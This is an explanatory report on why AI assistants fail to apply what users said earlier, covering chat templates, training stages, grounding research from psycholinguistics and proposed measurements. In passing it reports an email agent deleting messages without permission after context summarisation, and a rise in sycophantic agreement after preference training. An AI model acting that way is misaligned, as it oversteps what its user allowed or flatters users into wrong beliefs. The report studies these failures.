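# Do preference-trained assistants keep track of what a user has already said?

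## How assistants are trained and how they receive a user's earlier words

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Their developers train them further to answer questions and follow requests, and people mostly use them in conversations of several messages. Users mention things that should affect later answers, such as an allergy or a budget. Assistants often take these remarks into account, but sometimes they give a standard answer that contradicts one. Researchers have asked why this happens, and whether preference training, in which the model learns from people's choices between answers, makes it more or less common.

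In this invented example, an assistant loses track of what a user has said. The user asks for cooking advice and mentions that the new flat has no oven, only two gas rings. The assistant replies that many good meals need only that. The user then asks how long cooked rice keeps and gets a sensible answer. In the next message, four after the remark about the oven, the user asks what to make with some chicken thighs, and the assistant gives a recipe that begins by preheating the oven to 200°C.

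### What the model receives

When the model writes the recipe, the sentence about the missing oven is normally still there, word for word, in its context, which is all the text the model is given when it answers. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for developers, the input for each turn contains all the previous conversation plus the new message. Forgetting is therefore a less plausible explanation for this mistake than it would be if a person had made it.

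*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on this kind of training, describes how software called a chat template joins the messages into a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). The template marks where each message starts and ends and labels it with a role: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model's own replies. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's next turn, and the model continues from there. In the oven conversation, the model gets one short text with the remark near the top under a user label. The remark has the same label as the question about rice, and nothing in the format flags it as a lasting fact about the user's kitchen.

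A cooking chat of five messages is far too short for context length to cause problems. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives a limit of one million tokens for the company's newest models, and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. The software replaces earlier messages with a summary only when a conversation approaches the limit. Some chat products instead drop the oldest messages first. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the context grows, which can do harm long before the limit.

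If the user had mentioned the oven in another chat last week, the model would have only what a separate memory system carried over. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* says that ChatGPT does not remember every detail from past chats and advises users to save anything it should always remember. OpenAI has also written that the saved notes depended on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember something, and tended to become outdated.

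Figures for this memory system suggest that having a fact available and acting on it may be separate abilities. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's own 2026 scores of 82.8% for factual recall and 71.3% for adherence to preferences, up from 67.9% and 55.3% a year earlier. The gap between the two scores is only weak evidence, because they may rest on questions of unequal difficulty. In this report, recall means correctly restating, when asked, what the user said earlier, and application means giving an answer that respects it without being reminded.

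### The stages of training

Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, mostly from the web. In Lambert's example, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" continues with the same question about Germany and Italy, because such questions often appear in lists. Its training text presumably also includes many chicken recipes that begin by preheating the oven.

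Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer collects example conversations with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training recipe became standard, used on the order of 10,000 examples. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million, most of them written by other models. SFT trains the model to predict only the assistant's words. The user's messages serve as context, and in one common variant so do all the assistant's replies except the last. Some researchers call this stage instruction tuning, while others use that name for the whole process of turning a base model into one that follows requests.

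Preference training then moves the model towards answers that people, or a model standing in for them, choose over alternatives. It uses preference comparisons, each consisting of a conversation up to some point, two candidate replies, and a judgement about which is better. Lambert reproduces an early interface from Anthropic in which a paid labeller chats with the model, reads two possible replies and marks a preference on an eight-point scale. Training reduces that mark to a win or loss. Professional labellers who follow long written instructions do much of this work. Companies also show ordinary users two replies and record the choice, and very often now another AI model judges the replies.

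The winning reply in a comparison only has to beat the other one, and both can be wrong. If both recipes call for an oven, one of them still wins. In conversations of several turns, developers usually collect a preference on the last reply alone, and the judge may not have written the earlier messages. A judge who skims those messages could easily pick the more appetising recipe. A comparison therefore trains a model to attend to an earlier remark only when the two replies differ in how they treat it and the judge notices. This doesn't mean that comparisons generally train models to ignore the user.

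Developers use comparisons to train assistants in two main ways. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they first train a reward model on the comparisons to score chosen answers higher than rejected ones. The assistant then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting point, because optimizing too hard for the score produces answers that score well but read badly. In the standard set-up, the assistant writes one answer to each prompt, and training doesn't take into account what the user would have said next.

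Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs directly, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the model as it was before this stage. Developers like it because it takes less compute and is more stable, and its inventors derived it as another route to the same goal as RLHF. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, proved that the two are equivalent only if the starting model does not favour the rejected answers too strongly. If it does, DPO can keep improving by its own measure while the rejected answer remains more probable than the chosen one. RLHF can also leave the rejected answer more probable, because the penalty for moving away from the starting model outweighs the reward, but that is the trade-off its designers intended. If SFT has left a model with a very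 strong preference for oven recipes, a round of preference training on exactly the right comparisons might weaken that preference without reversing it.

Current assistants usually also get reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where a program tests whether the sum is right or the code runs. The order and mixture of training stages vary. Tülu 3 went through SFT, then preference training, then a small run on checkable tasks. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had its large run on checkable problems early and was trained with a preference-based reward model only in the final stage. Some newer recipes train a set of specialist models and then train one model to match them. According to the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often leave out preference training for models that mainly solve checkable problems or work as agents.

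### Three causes of the oven error

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested what happens when a summary replaces the conversation. They told an email agent to suggest messages for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions while the full text was in the context. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software summarised it and a scripted message prompted the agent to carry on. The agent then deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the instruction.

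Losing the instruction explains most of that result but not quite all of it, because the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when the researchers restated the instruction straight after the summary. Their wider tests suggest that summaries preserve a user's conditions poorly. The summarising methods retained 17% of them on average, and long chats with many turns were the hardest case. This loss could well explain the problem for a user who returns to a month-old conversation, but it almost certainly doesn't explain the five-message chat about chicken.

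Models can accurately restate a user's earlier instructions and still fail to follow them. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) reports an experiment in which models developed ideas over several turns under a brief with fixed constraints. When asked at the end to restate the brief, they did so with 97.3% accuracy, including in runs where their ideas had broken it. The length of the conversation does not seem to be the cause, because the failures began early. Among the runs with pressure from the user that an automated auditor judged to be drifting from the brief, 95% received their first warning by the third turn. The study does not establish why the models drifted, but its possible explanations include deference to the latest message and a pull towards impressive ideas.

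*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes a conversation in which a user told the assistant at turn 9 never to recommend a product above $50. At turn 17, GPT-5.4 recommended headphones at $349. An assistant can also apply earlier information only partly. In a test conversation from *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a user mentions cat hair on the couch, and 43 turns later the conversation turns to lilies, which are poisonous to cats. A model may rule out the lilies but still suggest tulips or hyacinths, which are also dangerous to cats.

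Transcripts of ordinary use are weak evidence of when such a failure began. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, found cases where a user's constraint was missing from later code, but it was impossible to tell from the logs whether the model had never followed the constraint or had followed it at first and later dropped it. The study therefore added an experiment in which the user asks for a shopping-cart program, requires it to store all money as whole cents, makes an unrelated request, and then asks for the full code. Only runs in which the model obeyed the rule at first count towards the result.

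What a user says can influence a model's answer but be outweighed by a habit, such as recommending walking for short trips. The best measurements of this come from a puzzle that spread on social media in February 2026: the car wash is 50 metres away, so should I walk or drive? Most models say walk, although the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly seven open-weight models favoured "walk" over "drive" at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a coffee shop, where nobody needs the car. Plotted against distance, the two curves had much the same shape, but the car-wash curve was shifted towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Six of the seven models recommended walking to the car wash at short range and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, although the car is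 needed at every distance.

By analogy, "no oven" might make an oven recipe less likely, but not unlikely enough to prevent one, because chicken thighs are so often cooked in the oven. The analogy is imperfect because the puzzles don't state the constraint. When Li and colleagues added a clause stating it, three of the models that had missed it most often improved by 11 to 16 percentage points, so an explicit remark may influence a model more than an implied one. Their results make this cause plausible in the oven example but do not establish it.

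A single oven recipe doesn't show whether the assistant failed to use the remark about the oven or used it but gave more weight to something else. A tester can distinguish the two by requesting the chicken recipe many times with the remark in the conversation and many times without it. If oven recipes appear equally often in both sets, the remark had no effect. If they are rarer with the remark but still common, something outweighed it. The runs without the remark also show whether a model gives the right answer without using it, as an assistant that only ever suggests stovetop dishes would. On 100 paired scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option every time the constraint applied, but it also did so 18% of the time when an edit had removed the constraint, compared with 10% for human raters.

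Even if a model is clearly answering from habit, the habit could come from recipes on the web, from the example answers in SFT, from judges who liked a familiar-looking recipe, or from several of these together. Studies often compare a base model with a "tuned" one, which has usually been through every training stage its developer uses, so a fault in the tuned model may not come from preference training. To attribute the fault to one stage, researchers need copies of the model from just before and just after that stage.

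A few open models make that possible. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and *Olmo 3* (2025) also reports a run that skipped DPO. General test scores were better with DPO, although the two runs used somewhat different practice problems. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured a different behaviour, siding with the user when the user is wrong, after each stage of training the 7-billion-parameter version. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed up through the final stage. Preference pairs judged by a GPT model produced less of the behaviour than pairs selected by a fixed rule. Those two sets held 125,000 pairs each, while the set built specifically from conversations of several turns, the only kind in which a remark like the one about the oven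 could come up, held 10,000.

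## What research on human conversation says should be measured

To find out whether training makes assistants better or worse at using a user's earlier words, we need some idea of what "better" means. Since the 1960s, psychologists and linguists have studied how people do this with each other. Their work distinguishes several things that can go wrong and shows how people themselves fall short.

### How people establish that they understand each other

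Common ground is what the parties to a conversation take each other to know and accept. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argued that adding to it takes both speaker and listener, because the listener may be distracted, mishear a word or think of the wrong person. The simplest account requires only that the speaker say something. In Clark and Schaefer's model, every contribution has two phases: the speaker presents an utterance, and the listener accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. Grounding is the work speaker and listener do together to get from presentation to acceptance, including any checking and repair.

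Clark and Schaefer's examples come from British conversations that researchers secretly recorded around universities. In one, a man asks how much time Norman gets off. His partner says "pardon", the man asks again, and the partner says "oh" and answers that it is only Friday and Monday. On their account, the man has not managed to ask his question until he lets that answer stand. If his partner had named a monthly salary instead, that would have exposed a misunderstanding, and they would have needed several more turns to sort it out.

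A listener can give five main kinds of evidence of understanding, which Clark and Schaefer rank roughly from weakest to strongest: continuing to pay attention, starting a relevant next contribution, acknowledging with a nod or "uh huh", demonstrating understanding (such as by paraphrasing), and repeating the words exactly. This ranking probably doesn't carry over to language models. When a person repeats something exactly, they settle any doubt about whether they heard it. A model already has the user's words in its context and can copy them, so repetition is weak evidence that it will use them.

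The next contribution is more informative about a model, but only if it is relevant. In another of the recordings, one speaker mentions a boy from Gordonstoun, a Scottish boarding school. When someone asks the boy's name, the speaker carries on describing other students. Clark and Schaefer conclude that the question failed, because merely moving on to something else does not count as accepting it.

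By these standards, the assistant in the oven example grounds the user's remark when it replies that many good meals need only two gas rings. The user may then treat the missing oven as common ground and stop mentioning it. The assistant gives the oven recipe several messages later, so it would get full marks on a test that covered only its reply to the original remark.

How much evidence of understanding people need depends on what they are doing. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, say that partners aim for understanding that is "sufficient for current purposes". In British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time, which would be out of place in casual gossip. Partners can also set different standards from each other. A father teaching a five-year-old to play a game may keep checking long after the child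 thinks he has understood.

The medium also affects how often people acknowledge each other. Clark and Brennan expected people to choose the techniques that take the least combined effort. Saying "okay" takes almost no effort, and the listener can time it precisely, but typing it takes more and may interrupt the other person's typing. Two people who understand each other perfectly may therefore acknowledge less in a typed chat than they would aloud. When studies count grounding acts, such as clarifying questions and acknowledgements, in models before and after preference training, a low count is a fault only if people doing the same task in the same medium would produce more. Typing also leaves earlier messages on the screen, which gives a user more reason to assume that a remark about the oven still holds.

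Grounding something once should save work later, and Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) measured how much in *Referring as a collaborative process*. Two students sat with an opaque screen between them, each with the same 12 cards showing abstract tangram figures. One student, the director, had cards in a fixed order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange their own cards the same way. Both could talk as much as they liked. Each of eight pairs did this six times, with a new order each time.

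Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, while their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the end said only "the ice skater". The error rate was 2%, so the shorter descriptions worked.

Within the first round, descriptions got shorter by 4.6 words with each successive position because fewer cards remained to choose from. In the sixth round the drop was only 0.4 words per position, although the cards ran out just as fast. By then the pairs had settled on names and no longer depended on which cards were left. Matchers requested more description for 36% of placements in the first round, 12% in the second and 3% in the last. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) found that references were less efficient with a partner who had taken no part in the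 earlier conversation, which suggests that the short names worked because of the pair's shared history.

### How people fit what they say to the listener

Audience design means fitting what one says to the particular listener's knowledge, needs and history. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, argued that speakers design each utterance for specific listeners, and that listeners rely on this to work out what the speaker means. Clark and Marshall (1978), in *Reference Diaries*, argued that someone who says "she" or "Nancy" in everyday conversation usually has good evidence that the listener knows who that is. Users may rely on audience design from an assistant too. A user who has mentioned a nut allergy may assume that the next recipe takes it into account, and not check.

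Sociolinguists use the term more broadly. Bell, in *Language style as audience design* (1984), argued that how formally a person speaks depends on their audience. He pointed to newsreaders in New Zealand who read for more than one public radio station from the same studios, switching between stations through the day. Their style differed consistently from one station to another, and the stations had different audiences. A common explanation for such shifts was how much attention people paid to their own speech, but it is hard to believe that the newsreaders paid systematically more attention on one station than on another.

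Bell ranked the members of an audience by how much they should affect a speaker. The addressee comes first, then auditors, whom the speaker accepts as part of the group but doesn't address, and then overhearers, whom the speaker only knows to be there. Eavesdroppers have no effect, because the speaker doesn't know about them. Preference training blurs these roles, since the response that wins may suit the judge better than the user.

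A speaker can learn about a listener from the groups the listener belongs to or from what the listener has said. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) describes an experiment on group membership. People discussing postcards of New York used bare place names when they believed their partner was a fellow New Yorker, and fuller descriptions when they didn't. An assistant could adapt to a user in this way, perhaps by giving an obvious beginner simpler recipes, and still ignore the user's statement that they have no oven. To test whether an assistant uses what the user said, a researcher needs statements that nobody could guess from the rest of the conversation.

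Wu and Cai also review evidence that people work harder for partners they consider less competent. For example, people reuse a computer's words more when a start-up screen presents it as a basic system rather than an advanced one. Some users may repeat their constraints in every request for the same reason. An assistant could then look reliable in logs of real use even if it never had to apply an earlier remark without being reminded.

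### Where people fall back on their own viewpoint

People don't always take their partner into account. Horton and Keysar (1996) asked speakers to describe a figure while a second figure of a different size was visible, either to both people or to the speaker alone. Calling the target "small" helps the listener only if they can also see a larger figure. Speakers with time to plan took this into account, but under time pressure they largely did not.

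Keysar and colleagues (2000) found something similar in listeners. A director asked them to move objects around a set of shelves but couldn't see into some of the compartments. When the director asked for the small candle and the smallest candle was in one of those compartments, listeners often looked at it first and sometimes reached for it, although the director could not have meant it.

Later experiments found that common ground affects listeners earlier than this suggests. Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003) gave listeners two objects that fitted an instruction equally well, one of which the speaker couldn't see. Listeners favoured the shared object from the earliest moments, although the private one still drew some looks. The difference in design probably matters, because Keysar's hidden candle fitted the word "small" better than the correct candle did. Brown-Schmidt and colleagues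 (2008) found that listeners who were asked questions looked towards things only they could see, which makes sense because people seldom ask about what they can already see.

Researchers disagree about the mechanism behind these results. According to *Common Ground*, a University of Edinburgh web page on pragmatics, some think common ground is a separate adjustment that does not constrain ordinary speaking and understanding. Others think it depends mainly on memory, with some information about the partner coming to mind automatically and the rest requiring a deliberate search.

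*Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent figures for speakers, although their partner was a machine. It analysed how 56 people named objects on a grid for a speech agent. Grey squares marked the objects that only the person could see. People were far more likely to say "small" when the grid held a larger object of the same kind than when it didn't, even if the agent couldn't see the larger object. The odds of saying "small" were about twice as high when the agent could see the larger object, but the plausible range was from almost no difference to four times as high. This is a mild failure, because an unnecessary "small" causes the listener very little trouble.

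The oven error differs from all of these because participants in the experiments had to disregard something only they could see, whereas the assistant fails to use something both parties know. Still, a listener reaching for the candle that best fits the word resembles a model producing the recipe that best fits chicken thighs. The experiments also show that people make mistakes, so an assistant should be compared with people rather than with perfect performance. An assistant that contradicts its user 5% of the time may be doing no worse than an attentive friend, but finding out would require giving people the same task.

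### People and models as partners in the same task

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted the card-matching task for text chat and put people and a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) in both roles. The director saw 12 baskets in a target order. The matcher had the same baskets, plus a few extras so that the last choice wasn't trivial. The baskets had no obvious individual names, so each pair had to come up with its own. Each pair played four rounds in the same roles, with the baskets in a new order each time.

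The model was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off, because the researchers wanted quick replies. They gave it the full message history and instructed it to be concise. In the table below, description length is the total number of content words the director used to describe the baskets in a round.

| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Change in accuracy per round | Change in description length per round |
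|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 32 | about 80% | +4.0 points | −37 words |
| Model and human | 17 | about 85% | −15.3 points | −37 words |
| Human and model | 22 | lowest of the four | −1.1 points (no clear trend) | −32 words |
| Model and model | 18 | about 92% | −5.3 points | −2 words (no clear trend) |

Only the human pairs became more accurate, passing 90% by the fourth round with fewer words and fewer turns. Pairs of models used about three times as many words as human pairs in the first round, and their word count never fell. Model matchers typically repeated the whole description back and kept asking for confirmation even when there was no doubt. In one conversation, a human director settled on "the front facing rabbit with feet", taking the mention of feet from the model's question. The model confirmed it as the rabbit with red eyes and little feet, bringing back a detail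 the director had dropped.

Descriptions got shorter in both kinds of mixed pair, so length alone is a poor measure of common ground. When the model directed a human, most of the shortening came after the first round, and in later rounds the model increasingly used new words for baskets it had already described. In human pairs, more than half of the content words in a description came from the previous round's description of the same basket. Pairs of models reused at least 60%, but that was because their very long descriptions hardly varied.

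People in the mixed pairs rated their partner's adaptability at about 2.7 out of 5, while people with human partners rated theirs at about 4.7. Some human matchers at first asked the model clarifying questions but then appeared to give up.

Some of the model's errors came from losing track of the baskets. After the first round, model directors occasionally described baskets in the wrong order or described the wrong basket, which lowers accuracy however good the descriptions are. Reasoning seems to have helped. In follow-up runs with pairs of models, fourth-round accuracy was 77% without reasoning, 92% with low or medium reasoning effort, and 100% with high effort. Zeng and colleagues see no sign of common ground in these runs because accuracy did not rise steadily. But a pair that starts at 92% or 100% has little room to improve, and there were at most two runs per setting. The descriptions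 stayed long and repetitive even with reasoning, which supports their view better.

Jones and colleagues, also in 2026, found a different pattern with tangram figures. According to Zeng and colleagues' summary, pairs of models became more accurate and more consistent over 50 rounds, as human pairs did. Only pairs of a human and a model did badly, and asking the model for shorter, more humanlike descriptions did not fix this. Matchers could not reply, but both partners learned after every choice whether it was right, which may have helped the pairs of models to converge. Neither experiment compared a model before and after preference training, so the source of these habits is still unknown.

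Having the history can also hold a model back. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of models negotiated over a shared pool of resources for four rounds. Each model could find the best joint plan alone when it had all the information, but pairs often missed it. In some games, the researchers cleared one partner's context after every round. Two of the three models then reached the best plan less often, by 6 to 8 percentage points, so the history had evidently helped them somewhat.

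One of those two, Qwen 3.5 Flash, nevertheless did better with one partner's context cleared when the partners' goals were fully compatible. With their history intact, pairs of Qwen models repeated their previous plan in 61% of the rounds where they could have improved on a poor one (31 of 51), compared with 21% (5 of 24) when one partner's context had been cleared. These counts are small, but they suggest that a model can rely too much on what came before as well as too little.

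### Five abilities to measure

These findings suggest five abilities to measure separately in an assistant. The scheme is this report's own synthesis. The table applies it to the user who has two gas rings but no oven.

| Ability | What the user says later | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Asks what they said about their kitchen | No oven, two gas rings |
| Application | Asks what to make with chicken thighs | A recipe for the gas rings |
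| Updating | Says that one ring has broken, and later asks for a dinner recipe | A recipe that needs only one ring |
| Asking when something is missing | Asks for a dinner that suits their allergy, without ever having named it | A question about which allergy |
| Leaving a statement aside | Asks how long cooked rice keeps | An answer that doesn't bring up the oven |

Recall is the ability to repeat what the user has said. Sometimes that is all a user wants, but measuring recall is a poor substitute for measuring the other four abilities, because models can restate a brief almost perfectly after failing to follow it.

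The matcher shows application by picking the right card when they hear "the ice skater" in the sixth round. The director doesn't explain the phrase again, and a fair test of an assistant shouldn't remind it of earlier information either. If the user's request ends with "remember what I said about my kitchen", the test is easier because the user has told the assistant that the earlier remark matters.

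Updating means following the user's latest version when the user has changed or withdrawn an earlier statement. People often do this in conversation. In one of Clark and Schaefer's recordings, a speaker asks who evaluates a property, hears about surveyors, and explains that the question was about who decides the selling price. The partner drops the first interpretation and answers again. Clark and Schaefer add that when people give up an assumption, that change also becomes common ground. An assistant should therefore treat the second gas ring as gone, rather than weigh "two rings" against "one ring" as though the user had said both at once.

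A useful score has to reward questions that ask for necessary missing information and penalise questions that ask for information the user has already supplied. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's study, matchers often asked for more description in the first round but rarely in the last, when they already had what they needed. GPT-5.2 in the basket task would do well on a simple count of questions, even though many of its questions were about things that were already clear.

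Leaving a statement aside resembles ignoring the candle that the director can't see. Without a test of this ability, an assistant could do well on application by mentioning the user's missing oven in every reply. It would rarely contradict the user, but it would be tiresome to talk to. If training made a model refer to users' statements more often in general, application could improve while the ability to leave statements aside got worse, and a single combined score might not change.

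### The with-and-without comparison

The with-and-without comparison puts a number on the test suggested earlier, in which a tester requests the chicken recipe both with the remark about the oven and without it. An answer fits the statement if it does nothing that the statement rules out, and the effect of the statement is:

P(answer fits the statement | the user said it) − P(answer fits the statement | the user did not say it)

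P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose 70% of an assistant's chicken recipes need no oven when the user has mentioned not having one, and 50% need no oven when the user hasn't mentioned this. The effect of the remark is the difference, 20 percentage points. The 70% alone would overstate the effect, because half the recipes would have needed no oven anyway. The scores given earlier for Claude Opus 4.6 amount to an effect of 82 percentage points.

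The raw score still matters because it is mostly what the user cares about. A second assistant's recipes might need no oven 60% of the time with the remark and 10% of the time without it. The remark has a much larger effect on this assistant (50 points), but a user without an oven is better off with the first one. Researchers need the difference to tell whether an assistant uses what it has been told.

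The two measures can also move in opposite directions during training. Suppose that preference training raises the first assistant's share of suitable recipes from 70% to 80% with the remark, and from 50% to 70% without it. The assistant now contradicts fewer users, but the effect of the remark has halved from 20 points to 10. The gain comes from a general shift towards recipes that need no oven, not from closer attention to this user's kitchen. Part of the fall in the effect is due to a ceiling, however. When 70% of recipes are suitable without the remark, it can add at most 30 points, compared with 50 before training. As a share of that maximum, the effect has fallen only from 40% to 33%. Testers can reduce this problem by choosing requests for which the usual answer contradicts what the user said.

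Small samples can mislead here because the difference combines the errors of two estimates. With 100 runs of each kind, the 20-point effect has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, and with 1,000 it is about 4 points. These figures cover only one request, and a general claim about an assistant would need many different statements and requests.

In the version without the statement, it is better to replace the user's remark with an irrelevant one of similar length, such as "the new flat has a balcony", and let the assistant reply afresh. If a tester deletes the remark but keeps the assistant's reply about meals that need only two gas rings, much of the information is still in the context. The replacement also keeps the two conversations about equally long, so length doesn't account for any difference in the results.

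The same subtraction works for the other abilities if the tester changes what counts as success. For recall, the tester uses the runs without the statement to check whether the assistant still claims the user said they had no oven. For updating, the tester leaves out the correction and keeps the original statement. For asking, the tester compares how often the assistant asks when the information is missing with how often it asks when the user has supplied it. For leaving a statement aside, the difference should ideally be zero, because having an oven shouldn't affect the quality of the answer about rice.

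## What preference training rewards, in theory

Two short formulas describe what preference training aims for. Depending on the assumptions, they imply either that an assistant should get better at using what the user has said or that it may learn to give the standard oven recipe more often. The most important assumptions are about the raters, the people or models that choose between answers.

### From choices to answers

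Developers usually assume that raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links comparisons to scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, apply it to two answers in the same conversation:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the conversation so far, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and r(x, y) is the reward, a number for how good answer y is in conversation x. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the gap between two rewards into a probability. No gap gives 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. The gap is also the log-odds of winning. For example, an answer that wins 60% of comparisons has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the gap is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.405.

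Once developers have fitted a reward model to the raters' choices, RLHF trades high reward against closeness to the starting model. The best possible result of that trade-off is:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y | x) is the probability after training, and ∝ means "proportional to". β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. For any two answers, as Yang and colleagues write it, the log-odds after training are the log-odds before training plus the reward gap divided by β. The starting model's habits therefore carry over, and with β = 0.1 every reward gap counts ten times over.

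### The case that training should help

In both formulas, x includes the user's remark about the oven. An oven recipe can therefore get a high reward in one conversation and a low reward in another that differs only in that remark. Raters who read the conversation should see that a recipe the user can't cook is the worse answer, and the reward model can learn this from their choices. SFT only gives the model good answers to imitate, whereas a comparison can also include the mistake, labeled as the worse answer.

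Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) formalize a version of this argument in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. In their account, a user writes a prompt with some intent, and the rater infers that intent from the prompt before choosing between answers. They prove that a reward model's error on a comparison is no greater than the sum of two errors, one from judging the answers given the right context and one from guessing the context wrongly. When a user has already said that they have no oven, there is less context to guess. On this account, a conversation full of relevant remarks should be an easy case for preference training.

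The argument also applies when something a user said goes out of date. *HorizonBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences that change over time, defines the true reward by the user's current state, which a model has to infer from the history. If a user mentions having two gas rings and later says one has broken, a recipe that needs both should earn a low reward. Raters can teach a model to make this update only if they work out which statement is current themselves.

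### Why raters may reward something else

The rater is usually not the user, and a paid rater loses nothing by overlooking something the user said earlier. Few comparisons depend on an earlier statement, so a reward model can get most of them right by learning what makes answers good in general. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, distinguish rewards that depend on the prompt from rewards for features such as length and an agreeable tone, which an answer can have whatever the prompt. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer and used its error to measure how well the answer reflected the prompt.

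On pairs about everyday help, maths and safety, this measure distinguished original answers from restyled versions up to 87.7% of the time, but it was no better than chance at distinguishing the answers raters chose from those they rejected. We would expect this if both answers in a typical pair address the prompt about equally well. The result is only indirect evidence about remarks like the one about the oven, because a measure of overall content could easily miss a single contradiction.

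Raters also judge a single answer, not how the conversation ends. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that this puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage, because they help only a turn later, when the user has replied and the assistant can give a better answer. Suppose a user asks for a dinner that suits their allergy but doesn't name it. One reply gives a complete nut-free recipe, and the other asks which allergy they have. The recipe looks more helpful, but this user is allergic to shellfish, and the recipe might contain it.

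Zhang and colleagues think assistants often presume an interpretation likely because raters judge each reply without seeing the next turn. This fits the finding, covered below, that preferred answers contain fewer questions. It explains why assistants fail to ask much better than why they fail to use what the user has already said. If a recipe contradicts something the user said earlier, the rater can see the mistake without the next turn. Rewards computed over whole conversations would therefore help most with getting assistants to ask.

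Raters' preference for long answers is another problem. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in a survey with what they rewarded when rating answers. Length carried the most weight in the ratings, although the survey did not mention it. People who more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, but people's stated priorities had no detectable link to the weight they gave it. A single reward for length would therefore suit some people badly, even though their requests in other conversations hinted at what they wanted.

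A preference for longer replies doesn't necessarily favour ones that contradict the user. If a user has said they have no oven, a stovetop recipe can be as long as an oven recipe. The preference might instead favour a reply with one method for people who have an oven and another for people who don't. The user could cook from that reply, even though it takes no account of what they said.

Raters also seem to like familiar answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports earlier research finding that they favour answers that are likely under a base model, even among equally correct ones, and that collecting more comparisons does not remove this bias. Under the policy formula, the bias could strengthen a model's existing habits. If it adds α · log π_ref(y | x) to the reward, training raises the starting odds to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, odds of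 3 to 1 in favour of the oven recipe become 9 to 1. The bias strengthens whichever answer is more likely, so it would help a user whose remark had already made stovetop recipes more likely than oven ones.

### Averaging over users

Raters have different preferences, but a single reward is fitted to all of them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers are well off and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly better for most customers but much worse for students who need the money.

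Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in such a case, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the other available answers. When there are only two answers, this is the share of comparisons each one wins. In the Pell Grant example, suppose that reading about the grant is worth −1 to 80% of customers and +20 to the other 20%. Reading about it is then worth +3.2 on average, yet the answer that mentions it loses 80% of its comparisons.

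Averaging can also be harmless. If the hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every answer, the learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average value. Differences in who has an oven don't meet that condition, because lacking one makes oven recipes useless but doesn't affect stovetop recipes.

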